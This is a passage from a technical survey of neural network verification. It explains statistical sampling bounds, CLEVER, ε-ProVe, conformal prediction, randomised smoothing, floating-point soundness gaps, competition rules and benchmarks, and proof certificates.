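A test with 95% confidence has at most a 5% chance of certifying a network that breaks the claimed bound, but a particular certificate can still be less than 95% likely to be true. Suppose a company tests 1,000 networks on 299 random inputs each and certifies every network that has no failures as having a violation probability of at most 1%. If 100 of the networks never fail and the other 900 fail on 1.1% of inputs, the company will certify all 100 good networks and about 33 of the others. About 3.3% of the tests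 produce a false certificate, which is within the 5% allowed, yet a quarter of the certificates are false. To judge how likely one certificate is to be true, the company would need to know how common bad networks were before the tests.

### Sample size with no failures

The number 299 comes from a short calculation. If p is greater than ε, one random input passes with a chance below 1 − ε, and n independent inputs all pass with a chance below (1 − ε)ⁿ. To keep this chance at or below δ, the tester needs

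n ≥ ln δ / ln(1 − ε).

| Error tolerance ε | Samples at 95% confidence | Samples at 99.9% confidence |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 299 | 688 |
| 0.1% | 2,995 | 6,905 |
| One in a million | about 3.0 million | about 6.9 million |

Raising confidence from 95% to 99.9%, which cuts δ from 5% to 0.1%, multiplies the sample size by only 2.3. The sample size grows much faster as the error tolerance ε shrinks. At 95% confidence the tester needs about 3/ε samples, which rules the method out where an application needs an extremely low failure rate. The size of the network affects only how long each run takes, so the same formula applies to systems far too large for proofs, including language models.

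### Bounds when some samples fail

After a single failure the formula no longer applies, but the tester can still bound p. The Clopper–Pearson upper bound is the value of p at which k or fewer failures in n samples would have a chance of exactly δ:

Σᵢ₌₀ᵏ C(n, i) pⁱ (1 − p)ⁿ⁻ⁱ = δ.

Here C(n, i) is the number of ways to choose i samples out of n. With k = 0 the equation reduces to (1 − p)ⁿ = δ, the calculation above. To claim a violation probability of at most 1% with 95% confidence, a tester needs 299 samples with no failures, 473 with at most one, or 628 with at most two.

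Hoeffding's inequality gives a simpler bound that anyone can compute by hand:

p ≤ k/n + √(ln(1/δ) / 2n).

Hoeffding's inequality also works for the average of any quantity with a known range, such as the average danger score. But it is very loose for rare failures, because its square-root term is the same whether failures are common or rare. With 26 failures in 1,000 samples, the 95% upper bound is 3.6% by Clopper–Pearson and 6.5% by Hoeffding. To support "at most 0.1%" with no failures, Hoeffding's inequality needs about 1.5 million samples, while Clopper–Pearson needs 2,995.

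### The example under uniform sampling

For the example network, we can compute the violation probability exactly and see how often a tester would be misled. Let u = 1 − T/2, for T between 0 and 2. Every input with x₁ > 1 − u breaks the requirement, and these inputs form a strip of area 2u along the right-hand edge. Inputs also break it in two triangles next to the strip, at the top and bottom of the square, where x₁ + |x₂| exceeds T. Each triangle has area u²/2. The whole square has area 4, so the violation probability under uniform sampling is (2u + u²)/4.

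| Limit T | Violation probability | Chance that 100 samples all pass | Chance that 299 all pass | Chance that 2,995 all pass |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.9 | 2.56% | 7.5% | 0.04% | about 10⁻³⁴ |
| 1.999 | 0.025% | 98% | 93% | 47% |
| 2.5 | 0 | 100% | 100% | 100% |

At T = 1.999, nearly half of all testers who draw 2,995 samples will see no failure and report that at most 0.1% of inputs break the requirement. Their claim is true even though the property s(x) ≤ 1.999 is false, because the claim allows up to 0.1% of inputs to fail.

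The other 53% of testers find a counterexample, which proves that the property fails. A tester who finds one failure in 2,995 samples still gets a useful Clopper–Pearson upper bound of 0.16% on the failure rate. About 12,000 random samples would have a 95% chance of including a counterexample, whereas the regular grid of a million tests in the first section found none.

### How the claim fails

The formulas assume that the tester draws inputs independently from the distribution that matters, fixes the number of draws in advance and makes a single claim. The sample usually looks the same even when one of these assumptions is false.

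Sampling from the wrong distribution is probably the hardest problem, since engineers rarely know a system's operational profile precisely. Suppose the inputs in use are spread evenly over the strip 0.99 ≤ x₁ ≤ 1. This strip is only 0.5% of the square but contains every input that breaks s(x) ≤ 1.999, so the violation probability in use is 5%, not 0.025%. A tester can allow for a limited mismatch, because if no input is more than c times as likely in use as under D, the violation probability in use is at most cε. Here c = 200, so a bound of 0.1% under D becomes a bound of 20% in use.

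Dependent samples provide less information than the same number of independent ones. Consecutive video frames, for example, are nearly identical. If a tester draws 100 points from the square and runs the network 30 times on each, the chance that all 3,000 runs pass at T = 1.9 is 7.5%, the same as for 100 runs. For 3,000 independent points, it would be about 10⁻³⁴. A similar problem arises when engineers adjust a network until it passes a particular set of test inputs, because the network then depends on the sample. They need new inputs for the final test.

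A tester who keeps sampling until the result is favorable also loses the guarantee. A network that fails on 1.1% of inputs has a 3.7% chance of passing a batch of 299. If the tester draws another batch after each failed one, the network will more likely than not pass at least one of the first 20. A tester who wants several attempts can divide δ beforehand, with δ/2 for the first batch, δ/4 for the second and so on, so that the total risk never exceeds δ.

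If a tester makes 100 separate claims at 95% confidence, up to five may be false on average. To have 95% confidence that all 100 are true, the tester can use δ = 0.05/100 for each. For a tolerance of 1%, this takes only 757 samples per claim instead of 299. People tend to forget this correction when they test many networks and report only the best.

The violation probability is largely irrelevant when an adversary picks the inputs. Gradient descent refuted s(x) ≤ 1.999 in two steps from a good starting point, while random sampling needs about 4,000 draws on average. *A Statistical Approach to Assessing Neural Network Robustness* (Webb, Rainforth and colleagues, 2018) warns that counterexamples may even form a set of probability zero. For example, the stricter requirement s(x) < 2 fails only on the edge x₁ = 1. This edge has no area, so uniform sampling would never find a violation, but an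 attacker can enter (1, 0).

### Rare-event sampling

Plain sampling is hopeless when failures are as rare as one in a trillion. Webb and colleagues use adaptive multi-level splitting, a method that breaks one tiny probability into a product of larger ones. For the example network with T = 1.999, it works as follows:

1. Draw N random inputs and keep the tenth with the highest scores. The lowest score among them, about 1.634, becomes the first level.
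2. Copy the remaining inputs until there are N again. Move each copy by many small random steps, and undo any step that takes its score below the level. This spreads the copies over the part of the square where s is above 1.634.
3. Repeat with the new inputs. The next two levels are about 1.960 and 1.996.
4. About a quarter of the inputs above 1.996 are also above 1.999, so the estimate is 0.1 × 0.1 × 0.1 × 0.25 = 0.00025.

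This matches the true value of 0.025%. A probability of one in a trillion would take about twelve levels.

Webb and colleagues tested splitting on a small network that predicts whether two cars will collide. Of 500 properties, 172 had counterexamples. Splitting found counterexamples to all 172, while plain sampling with 10 billion points per property found none for eight of them. A typical run took about 3 seconds with splitting and 3 minutes with plain sampling. Splitting also handled an image classifier with about two million parameters, taking 5 to 15 minutes per estimate.

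The estimates can show changes that a yes-or-no result would not show. In one experiment, a digit classifier trained to withstand changes of 0.1 per pixel began to lose robustness to changes of 0.3 after about 20 passes through the training data.

If the method finds a counterexample, the property certainly fails. If it finds none, it returns zero, without a confidence level, once its estimate drops below a chosen threshold. The estimate is unbiased only if the random steps spread the inputs properly over each level, and no finite number of steps guarantees this.

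Suppose the example network's score jumps to 3 on a tiny patch around (−0.5, 0), covering a millionth of the square. An initial sample of 10,000 inputs would have only a 1% chance of hitting the patch. If it missed, splitting would move all its inputs toward the right-hand edge, where ordinary scores are highest, and would report zero for T = 2.5. Plain sampling with 3 million inputs would have a 95% chance of finding the patch. Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter (2019), in *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing*, decided against using splitting because it seemed to lack formal high-probability guarantees.

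### CLEVER and estimates of a maximum

The patch also shows why samples alone can't bound a maximum, since a higher peak may always lie between them. Samples can support claims about probabilities and averages because a narrow peak hardly changes a probability, and changes an average little if the output has a known range. *Statistical Verification of Quantitative Hyperproperties* (Ahmadian and Torfah, 2026), which covers checking how much information a program leaks, therefore uses Hoeffding's inequality for averages. For maxima, it uses extreme value theory, which describes how the largest of many random values behaves.

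CLEVER, the robustness score mentioned in the first section, also relies on extreme value theory. *Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks* (Weng, Zhang and colleagues, 2018) starts from a theorem: if the correct label leads a rival by a margin g, and this margin changes by at most K per unit of distance, the rival can't overtake it within a distance of g/K. At the point (0, 0) in the example network with T = 1.9, the margin is 1.9 and changes by at most 2 per unit of distance. The theorem therefore guarantees a safe radius of at least 0.95, which is the exact radius in this case.

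K is hard to find. CLEVER computes the slope at 1,024 random points near the input, records the steepest, and repeats this 500 times. It then fits a reverse Weibull distribution to the 500 recorded slopes. This distribution has a highest possible value, which CLEVER uses as K.

The theorem behind the fit applies in the limit as batch size grows, so for batches of 1,024 the distribution is an approximation. The fitted endpoint therefore has an error that the score doesn't reflect. If the estimate of K is too low, the radius is too large and overstates the network's robustness. For example, on a box of half-width 0.26 around (−0.5, 0), the example network is flat except in two corners, where the slope is 2. Together, these corners cover 0.15% of the box, so a sample of 100 points has an 86% chance of missing both and giving an estimated slope of zero. CLEVER draws 512,000 points, but an image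 has far more dimensions, so the sample can still miss a steep region.

Weng and colleagues checked the fit with a statistical test, which rejected the reverse Weibull distribution for almost none of their images. The records are therefore consistent with the distribution, but the test doesn't limit the error in its endpoint. They also compared CLEVER scores with real attacks, which is more informative. For the image classifier Inception-v3, an attack aimed at the least likely label succeeded with a change smaller than the CLEVER score on 25% of the images. The rate was at most 4% for two other classifiers. Weng and colleagues note that the differences were fairly small, but a proved lower bound would never exceed the size of a successful attack.

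*Gradient Masking Causes CLEVER to Overestimate Adversarial Perturbation Size* (Goodfellow, 2018) supports the objection from the first section with the example of a network that first rounds every pixel to one of 255 levels. The network's output is flat almost everywhere and jumps between levels, so the slope at random points is zero and the CLEVER score indicates high robustness even if the network is fragile. Replacing the jumps with very steep ramps makes the function continuous, as CLEVER's theory requires, but random points still almost always miss the ramps.

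*On Extensions of CLEVER* (2018), a reply from CLEVER's developers, points out that the method samples many points and is therefore likely to escape a region with uninformative slopes. It treats rounding layers as a separate case that needs an extension. The sampling argument is a reasonable defence of CLEVER as a way to compare networks, but it doesn't give a bound.

### Tolerance limits and ε-ProVe

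If n inputs are drawn independently at random, then with confidence 1 − (1 − ε)ⁿ, at most a fraction ε of all inputs produce an output larger than the largest one sampled. This doesn't bound the maximum, because the remaining inputs could produce larger outputs. Samuel Wilks published the result in 1942, and it holds for any continuous distribution of outputs. For the example network, sampling 299 random inputs gives 95% confidence that at most 1% of inputs produce an output above the largest sampled. The guarantee doesn't apply to SobolBox, because its points come from a fixed, evenly spread sequence and an optimiser, not from independent draws.

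*Enumerating Safe Regions in Deep Neural Networks with Provable Probabilistic Guarantees* (Marzari, Corsi and colleagues, 2024) uses such tolerance limits to map the safe part of an input region. Its tool, ε-ProVe, draws n random inputs from a box and labels the box safe if all of them meet the requirement, or unsafe if all of them break it. Otherwise it splits the box in two and tests each half, down to a minimum size.

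The tool's guarantee is that, with confidence α, at most a fraction 1 − R of each "safe" box is unsafe. (Here α is the confidence itself, not the risk of error.) Since the claim covers all m boxes together, the sample size includes a correction for multiple claims:

n ≥ ln(1 − α^(1/m)) / ln R.

For R = 99.5% and α = 99.9%, one box needs 1,379 samples and 10,000 boxes need about 3,200 each. Marzari and colleagues use 3,500 per box.

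The formula takes m to be the number of boxes in the final result, but every box that the tool tests is another chance for a bad box to pass. A cautious user would set m to the number of tests instead. Doubling m adds only about 140 samples per box.

On a network with two inputs, ε-ProVe labelled 78.5% of the region safe in 0.4 seconds, while an exact method took almost four hours to find that 79.1% was safe. For one ACAS Xu query, it labelled 97.5% of the region safe in 27 seconds, compared with an estimate of 99.3% from a million random samples. The million samples give a better estimate of the safe proportion, but they don't show where the safe inputs are.

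"Safe" has a weaker meaning here than in the section on approximate guarantees, where a proof covered every input labelled safe. For T = 1.999, ε-ProVe would label the whole square safe after its first 3,500 samples in 42% of runs. Its guarantee permits this because it allows up to 0.5% of the inputs labelled safe to be unsafe. A monitor built from this result would accept those unsafe inputs, which are the ones an attacker would choose.

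### Conformal prediction

NNV and n2v can use conformal prediction when a network or input region is too large for their exact methods. Ladner and colleagues report that NNV's version scales better but gives only probabilistic guarantees.

Lindemann, Zhao and colleagues (2024) explain the basic method in *Formal Verification and Control with Conformal Prediction*. The user draws K random inputs, computes a score for each and sorts the scores from lowest to highest. The bound C is the score in position ⌈(K + 1)(1 − δ)⌉, where the brackets mean rounding up. The score of one further input from the same distribution is at most C with probability at least 1 − δ.

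The proof uses only symmetry among the inputs: if all K + 1 come independently from the same distribution, the new input's score is equally likely to have any rank. With K = 99 and δ = 0.05, C is the 95th lowest score, and the new score has a 95% chance of ranking among the lowest 95 of the 100. For the example network under uniform sampling, C would be around 1.81. The user could then correctly say that the next random input has at least a 95% chance of meeting s(x) ≤ 1.9, even though the property fails.

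The 95% is an average over both the K calibration inputs and the new input, so it hides the risk that an unlucky calibration sample makes C too low. For δ = 0.001, conformal prediction needs only 999 calibration inputs, with C as their largest score, while the zero-failure formula requires 2,995 samples for a tolerance of 0.1%. The chance that more than 0.1% of inputs will score above the largest calibration score is 37% with 999 calibration inputs and 5% with 2,995. A user who calibrates once and then runs the system a million times needs the stronger zero-failure guarantee, because all million runs depend on the same C.

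Conformal prediction can also produce a set of outputs instead of a single bound. If that set lies entirely inside the safe set, this is evidence that the requirement usually holds. VNN-COMP's answer format has no place for δ or D, so an "unsatisfiable" based on this evidence would be as ambiguous as one from SobolBox.

### Randomised smoothing

Randomised smoothing uses random samples to support a claim about the worst case. It does so by changing the classifier. Cohen and colleagues start with any classifier f and build a smoothed classifier g. To classify an input x, g considers copies of x with random Gaussian noise of standard deviation σ in every coordinate, and returns the label that f gives most often:

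g(x) = the label c with the highest P(f(x + noise) = c).

Suppose f gives label A to a share p of the noisy copies, with p above one half. Cohen and colleagues prove that g returns A for every input closer to x than

R = σΦ⁻¹(p),

measured in Euclidean distance. The function Φ⁻¹ converts a probability into a number of standard deviations of the normal distribution. With σ = 0.5 and p = 0.9, it gives 1.28, so R = 0.64.

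The proof bounds how much an attacker can reduce A's share of the noisy copies by moving x a distance d, which shifts the whole cloud of copies by d. Among all classifiers that give A a share p of the original cloud, A's share falls most for the one with a flat boundary at right angles to the shift, at a distance of σΦ⁻¹(p) from x. Even with this classifier, A keeps its majority until the centre of the cloud reaches the boundary, at d = σΦ⁻¹(p). Since f might be this classifier, knowing p alone isn't enough to guarantee a larger radius.

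For the example network, let f return "alarm" if s(x) > 1.9 and "safe" otherwise, and let the noise extend beyond the square. With σ = 0.5, f returns "safe" for about 96.9% of noisy copies of (0, 0), so g returns "safe" everywhere within a distance of 0.93 from that point. The original classifier f happens to return "safe" up to a distance of 0.95.

Now change f so that it also returns "alarm" inside a disc of radius 0.01 around (0.02, 0). Only one noisy copy in 5,000 falls in the disc, so the radius for g is still 0.93, but f now changes its label 0.01 from the input. The certificate applies only to g, so an engineer who certifies g and then deploys f has no guarantee. Deploying g requires running f many times for every prediction.

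Nobody can compute p exactly for a neural network, so the CERTIFY procedure estimates it. It first uses a small sample to guess the most common label. It then draws n fresh noisy copies, usually 100,000, and computes a Clopper–Pearson lower bound on p with confidence 1 − α, usually with α = 0.001. If the bound is above one half, CERTIFY uses it in the formula for R; otherwise it abstains. *Provably Robust Adversarial Examples* (2020) therefore describes the result as a probabilistic guarantee for a chosen σ and α.

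The parameter α limits the chance of a false certificate for each input. With α = 0.001, a set of 10,000 certified images may contain about ten false certificates. The radius R is limited by n, the number of copies. If f gives the same label to all 100,000 copies, the lower bound on p is 0.99993 and R is 3.8σ. With 10 million copies, R would rise only to 4.8σ. A larger σ also raises this maximum radius, but the extra noise makes f less accurate.

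The verifier generates the noise, so the certificate for one input doesn't depend on an operational profile. It covers an adversary who knows everything about f and can move x anywhere within the radius. The input distribution matters only for estimating how often such certificates will be available in use.

Certified accuracy is the share of test images that g classifies correctly with a certified radius of at least r. Cohen and colleagues gave these figures for ImageNet, a collection of photographs with 1,000 labels:

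| Radius r | Certified accuracy | Ordinary accuracy of g |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 49% | 67% |
| 1.0 | 37% | 57% |
| 2.0 | 19% | 57% |
| 3.0 | 12% | 44% |

On the scale used here, a change of size 1.0 can move one colour value from its minimum to its maximum, or shift 1,000 values by 8 brightness steps each.

These figures date from 2019, and later methods have improved on them. Carlini, Tramèr and colleagues (2022) reached 71% at radius 0.5 in *(Certified!!) Adversarial Robustness for Free!* by using a separate network to remove the noise before classification. VNN-COMP doesn't measure smoothed classifiers, so its 2025 and 2026 results show only what verifiers can prove about a network itself. For example, the TinyImageNet classifier in the section on approximate guarantees had a proved accuracy of 27.8% when every value could change by one brightness step.

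A rough conversion allows the two kinds of result to be compared. An ImageNet picture has 150,528 colour values, and changing all of them by one step gives a Euclidean distance of about 1.5. At that radius, the 2019 smoothed classifiers had a certified accuracy between 19% and 37%, on larger images and with more labels than TinyImageNet. Smoothing therefore works at a scale that has been difficult for proofs, but its certificates apply to g, and each has a small chance of being false.

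### What is random in each claim

Two tools can both report "99.9%" and mean different things, because the percentage refers to different random events.

| Method | What it promises | What is random |
|---|---|---|
| Zero-failure test, Clopper–Pearson, Hoeffding | The violation probability under D is below the stated bound | The tester's sample from D |
| Multi-level splitting | An estimate of the violation probability, with no proved error limit | The initial inputs and the random steps |
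| CLEVER | An estimate of the safe radius, with no proved error limit | The points sampled around one input |
| ε-ProVe | At most a fraction 1 − R of each "safe" box is unsafe | The points sampled in all the boxes |
| Conformal prediction | The next input from D scores at most C | The calibration sample and the next input together |
| Randomised smoothing | g keeps its label for every change smaller than R | The noise added to one input |

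## When a reported proof is wrong: rounding, bugs and checkable proofs

A verifier can wrongly report "holds" because of a bug in its code or rounding errors in its calculations. Even when the proof is correct for the network as a mathematical formula, the deployed program can behave differently.

### The formula and the program

Most verifiers treat a network as a function on real numbers, with exact sums. The deployed program, however, uses floating-point arithmetic, which keeps a fixed number of significant digits and rounds the result of every operation, so a sum can depend on the order of the additions.

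Suppose a computer keeps three significant digits and has to add 1000, 4, 3 and 3. If it adds the small numbers first, it gets 10 and then 1010, which is exact. If it starts with 1000, then 1000 + 4 = 1004 rounds back to 1000, and so does the sum after adding each 3. Real computers keep more digits, but the order of addition can still change the result. In double precision, which keeps about 16 digits, 2⁵³ − 2⁵³ + 1 gives 1, but 2⁵³ + 1 − 2⁵³ gives 0. In single precision, which keeps about 7 digits, this already happens at 2²⁴, about 17 million.

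A unit in a large network may add up thousands of products, in an order that depends on the hardware, the software library and the number of inputs the program processes at once. On some systems the order changes from run to run, because many processors share the work and finish at different times.

Rounding can make even the example network break a correctly proved bound. Suppose both inputs stay between −0.95 and 0.95, so that the true maximum of s is 1.9 and a verifier can prove s(x) ≤ 1.9 by splitting on phases. When the network runs in single precision at (0.95, 0.5), the computer stores 0.95 as a slightly smaller number, so the input is inside the region and the exact score is 1.89999998. But x₁ + x₂ rounds up from 1.44999999 to 1.45000005, the final sum rounds up again, and the program returns 1.9000001, which is above the bound.

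An excess of one ten-millionth hardly matters for a danger score, and a requirement with some margin would still hold. Quantisation, which stores weights with far fewer digits to save memory and time, can cause much larger differences. If every weight in the example network were 0.98 instead of 1, the maximum over the square would be 1.96, and a verifier could prove s(x) ≤ 1.97. A chip that stores weights in steps of 0.05 would round 0.98 to 1, and the deployed network's maximum would be 2. The engineer should therefore verify the quantised network rather than the original.

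Cordeiro, Daggitt and colleagues call the difference between the verified model and the deployed program the implementation gap. Random tests avoid it if the tester runs them on the deployed system.

### Verifiers tested against deployed networks

In *No Soundness in the Real World*, Szász, Bánhelyi and Jelasity (2025) call a verifier theoretically sound if its bounds hold for the exact network, and practically sound if they hold for every output the deployed program might produce. To test the difference, they built networks that classify images normally in some computing environments and wrongly in others.

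They started with a classifier of handwritten digits and ran the altered versions in eight environments, covering every combination of two software libraries, two types of processor and two batch sizes. With the PyTorch library on a graphics processor, one network classified 98.11% of the test images correctly when it processed them ten at a time, but only 0.11% when it processed them one at a time.

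They then ran ten verifier set-ups, covering eight tools, on the first 100 test images. A set-up passed only if it did not prove robustness for any of the images.

| What the network's behaviour depends on | Where it misclassified images | Set-ups that passed |
|---|---|---|
| Single or double precision | In one of the two precisions | 0 of 10 |
| Order of additions, version 1 | In 5 of 8 environments | 10 of 10 |
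| Order of additions, version 2 | In 1 of 8 environments | 4 of 10 |
| Order of additions, version 3 | In 0 of 8 environments | 0 of 10 |

Version 1 misclassifies images even in exact arithmetic, so any theoretically sound verifier should detect it. Versions 2 and 3 behave normally in exact arithmetic, so a proof that they are robust is true of the exact network and false only of some deployments. The tools' mathematics may still be correct, but their proofs guarantee less than a user might assume. Szász and colleagues attribute the four passes on version 2 to luck, because those tools happened to use wider intervals or a different order.

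The precision result seems the most worrying in practice, since a user can easily verify a network in double precision and deploy it in single precision. Version 3 never misbehaved in any environment the researchers tried. They argue that a verifier should detect it anyway, because it is very hard to list every order of operations a complex system might use.

All these networks were designed to fail, and rounding would rarely change an ordinary network's behaviour this much. The tests matter most to a user who gets a network from a supplier they don't trust. But even a tiny rounding difference can change an ordinary classifier's answer when two labels have nearly equal scores. Szász and colleagues cite a 2025 paper by Shanmugavelu and colleagues, who produced misclassifications just by changing the order of operations.

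### Outward rounding

A verifier also rounds its own calculations, which can make its bounds wrong. The standard method for preventing this is outward rounding, which rounds every lower bound down and every upper bound up. With three significant digits, the sum 1.23 + 0.456 = 1.686 becomes the interval from 1.68 to 1.69. If the verifier does this at every step, the final interval contains the exact result.

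The interval also contains the deployed program's result if the program uses the same precision and adds in the same order. If the order differs, the result may fall outside the interval. In the sum of 1000, 4, 3 and 3, a verifier that adds the small numbers first never has to round, so its interval contains only 1010. A program that starts with 1000 returns 1000, which is outside the interval. Szász and colleagues prove that such cases exist for standard floating-point arithmetic in every rounding mode. Linear relaxation has the same weakness, and so do methods based on zonotopes (symmetrical shapes that some verifiers use in place of boxes), even with widening for rounding errors.

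To get the tightest bounds that cover every order of addition, a verifier would have to find the orders that give the smallest and largest results. Adding the numbers from largest to smallest doesn't always give these results, and Szász and colleagues suspect that finding the right orders is NP-hard.

Looser bounds are easy to get. A standard result in numerical analysis limits the error of a sum of n terms, in any order, to about n × u × (the sum of the terms' absolute values), where u is about 6 × 10⁻⁸ in single precision. For 1,000 terms whose absolute values add up to 10, the limit is about 0.0006. To cover all orders, a verifier could widen the bounds on each sum by its error limit. But the extra width would accumulate from layer to layer, and the verifier could no longer prove some true requirements.

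Another approach is to restrict the deployed program. If it always uses the same order of operations, precision and rounding rules, a verifier that follows them exactly can be practically sound. Fixed-point arithmetic also helps. It stores numbers as whole multiples of a small step, so addition requires no rounding and the order doesn't matter unless a sum grows too large to store.

The developers of PyRAT, which came third in the 2026 competition, say that it maintains "floating-point soundness on CPU". They don't specify in their short description whether this covers only the exact network or also a deployed program that might do the arithmetic in a different order. Szász and colleagues didn't test PyRAT, but they say they know of no method that is sound when the order varies. The claim is also limited to CPUs. PyRAT competed without a graphics processor in 2025 but used one in 2026, so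 the claim may not cover all of the 1,586 proofs it reported in 2026.

### Counterexamples that are only nearly valid

Rounding also complicates checking counterexamples. Before 2026, the VNN-COMP organisers accepted a counterexample that missed the specification's constraints by no more than a fixed tolerance. Ladner and colleagues explain that this changes the query. With a tolerance of 0.0001 on the inputs, a tool could refute s(x) ≤ 2 with the point (1.0001, 0), where the score is 2.0002. That point is outside the square and the requirement holds inside it, so another tool could correctly prove the requirement. The organisers might then accept both answers, which is probably how they came to credit both a proof and a counterexample for at least 19 CIFAR-100 queries in 2025.

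Since 2026, the input must satisfy the specification exactly. The organisers then recompute the output on a CPU with a fixed version of ONNX Runtime, a program for running networks. The next table shows how the rule would apply to three queries about the example network on the full square.

| Requirement | Submitted input | Recomputed score | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| s(x) ≤ 1.9 | (1, 0) | 2 | Valid. It earns points, and any proof of this requirement counts as wrong. |
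| s(x) ≤ 2.00005 | (1, 0) | 2 | Within 10⁻⁴ of a violation. It earns points but can't refute a proof. |
| s(x) ≤ 2 | (1.00005, 0) | 2.0001 | Invalid, because the input is outside the square. The tool loses points. |

The organisers introduced the middle category because a genuine counterexample near the limit may give a slightly different output when another program runs the network. In the table, however, the requirement s(x) ≤ 2.00005 is true, so the tool that reports the counterexample earns points for a false answer. A tool that proves the requirement also earns points, so contradictory answers can still both score. But the organisers now record that the counterexample is valid only within the tolerance, and the other tool no longer loses 150 points because of it.

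The rule can also count a mathematically correct proof as wrong. In the example with both inputs between −0.95 and 0.95, single-precision arithmetic gives a score of 1.9000001 at (0.95, 0.5). If ONNX Runtime rounds in the same way, this input counts as a valid counterexample to s(x) ≤ 1.9, although the bound holds in exact arithmetic. Ladner and colleagues acknowledge that a fixed environment makes such borderline decisions reproducible, but that they still depend on the implementation. The environment also differs slightly between tools, because the organisers run the check on whichever type of machine the tool's developers chose.

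### SoundnessBench

A valid counterexample shows that a reported proof is wrong, but someone has to find it. In *SoundnessBench*, Zhou, Shen and colleagues (2024) trained networks to contain hidden counterexamples, so that the counterexamples are known in advance.

For half of the queries, they plant a counterexample by choosing a random input in the region and training the network to give it a wrong label by a small margin. At the same time, they train the network to give the right label wherever an attack looks for errors. They discard any query for which a stronger attack finds a counterexample, or for which the trained network doesn't give the chosen input the wrong label. The other half have no planted counterexample, so a developer can't assume that every requirement fails.

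The collection has 26 networks of several types and 206 hidden counterexamples. A verifier that claims to have proved a query that has a hidden counterexample must have a bug. Zhou and colleagues report that the benchmark exposed bugs in three well-established tools: α,β-CROWN, Marabou and NeuralSAT.

A smaller version with 60 queries was part of the 2026 competition.

| Tool | Correct proofs | Valid counterexamples | Wrong answers |
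|---|---|---|---|
| Vibecheck | 14 | 39 | 0 |
| α,β-CROWN | 14 | 45 | 1 |
| PyRAT | 14 | 7 | 0 |
| n2v | 0 | 14 | 0 |
| CORA | 14 | 0 | 0 |
| SuperSimple | 11 | 0 | 0 |
| NeuralSAT | 14 | 13 | 8 |

These wrong answers may not be false proofs, since the organisers put missing and invalid counterexamples in the same column. They didn't use the known answers for scoring, though they may do so in future, so in 2026 a tool lost points for a false proof only if some tool found the hidden counterexample. Few false proofs could have gone unpenalised, because α,β-CROWN alone found 45 counterexamples, and at most 46 queries could have one if we exclude the 14 that five tools proved.

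Making no errors on this benchmark is only modest evidence that a tool is sound. A tool can avoid errors by leaving difficult queries unanswered, and the benchmark tests only the parts of its code that these networks use. The competition version includes a simple feedforward network and a residual network but omits the original collection's vision transformers.

This matters for ACT, which reported proofs for all 200 queries about vision transformers in 2026, when no other tool proved more than 123. Marabou also reported proofs for every query in a vision transformer benchmark in 2023, but Zhou and colleagues report that this result later turned out to be unsound because of problems with an external solver. ACT didn't enter SoundnessBench in 2026, so that benchmark hasn't tested its soundness.

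ACT internally checks its bounds against sample runs of the network. In the example network, if a bug led a verifier to conclude that x₁ + x₂ never exceeds 0.9, a single run at (1, 0) would show the error. This check takes little compute and can find bugs in code that no benchmark covers. But it can miss errors that affect only unsampled inputs and errors in later steps, such as a forgotten case. The organisers counted ten wrong answers against ACT on other benchmarks.

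### Proof certificates

Benchmarks test a verifier on a selection of queries, while a proof certificate lets a separate program check the verifier's answer to the user's own query. For a ReLU network, a certificate for "unsatisfiable" usually consists of a tree of cases, with a short calculation showing that each case contains no counterexample.

Take the requirement s(x) ≤ 2.5. A counterexample would need y₁ + y₂ > 2.5, where y₁ and y₂ are the outputs of the two ReLUs. The certificate splits on the first ReLU and, if it is active, on the second. In each case it lists known facts and a multiplier for each one:

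| Case | Facts to add, with their multipliers | Sum |
|---|---|---|
| First ReLU inactive | y₁ = 0; y₂ ≤ ½(x₁ − x₂) + 1; ½ × (x₁ ≤ 1); ½ × (−x₂ ≤ 1) | y₁ + y₂ ≤ 2 |
| First active, second inactive | y₁ = x₁ + x₂; y₂ = 0; 1 × (x₁ ≤ 1); 1 × (x₂ ≤ 1) | y₁ + y₂ ≤ 2 |
| Both active | y₁ = x₁ + x₂; y₂ = x₁ − x₂; 2 × (x₁ ≤ 1) | y₁ + y₂ ≤ 2 |

Every sum contradicts y₁ + y₂ > 2.5, so no counterexample exists. Farkas's lemma guarantees that suitable multipliers exist whenever a set of linear constraints has no solution.

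The checker doesn't need to know how the solver found the cases or the multipliers. It only has to confirm that:

- the cases cover both phases of every ReLU on which the certificate splits
- every fact comes from the query, the network or the assumptions of the case
- no inequality has a negative multiplier
- the sum contradicts the existence of a counterexample.

The certificate must also justify some of the facts it uses. For example, the line y₂ ≤ ½(x₁ − x₂) + 1 is valid only because x₁ − x₂ lies between −2 and 2, so the certificate must derive those limits from the ranges of x₁ and x₂. This requirement would catch the type of bug described earlier, in which a solver wrongly assumes that both sums are at most 0.9 and "proves" s(x) ≤ 1.9. The checker would reject that certificate because no valid combination of facts gives a limit of 0.9.

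A checker can also protect against rounding in the solver by using exact fractions. Suppose rounding changes the multiplier 2 in the last row to 1.999999. The sum then contains a leftover term of 0.000001 × x₁, which is at most 0.000001 on the square. The checker can add this amount to the limit and still get a contradiction, because 2 is well below 2.5. The requirement s(x) ≤ 2 leaves no such margin, so the multipliers would have to be exact.

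The size of a certificate depends mainly on the number of cases. One network in the experiments by Ren and colleagues had 1,024 ReLUs and a search tree of 2,535 subproblems, about 1,270 of which would be final cases. With around four constraints per ReLU, each case needs up to 4,000 multipliers, so the certificate would contain about five million numbers, or roughly 40 megabytes. That is manageable, but the number of cases can grow exponentially with the number of ReLUs, and a solver that produces certificates has to store the details of every case instead of discarding them.

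Checking is much easier than solving. For each case, the checker does about as much arithmetic as a few runs of the network, and it doesn't have to search for good splits or multipliers. But exact fractions slow each operation, especially if the numbers have many digits.

In 2022, Omri Isac, Clark Barrett, Min Zhang and Guy Katz published a method for producing such proofs in the verifier Marabou. Zhou and colleagues point out that proof production is tied to a particular verifier, so it can't test most of the others. Developers have to build it into each tool. Ladner and colleagues cite papers from 2025 and 2026 on generating proofs, but the competition doesn't yet require verifiers to produce them.

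A certificate also can't show that the engineer wrote the right requirement, or that the checker and the product use the same network file. If its facts describe real-number arithmetic, it doesn't guarantee what the floating-point program will output. For example, a certificate for s(x) ≤ 1.9 with both inputs between −0.95 and 0.95 would pass every check, but the single-precision program would still return 1.9000001.

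### Vibecheck: a verifier written with AI

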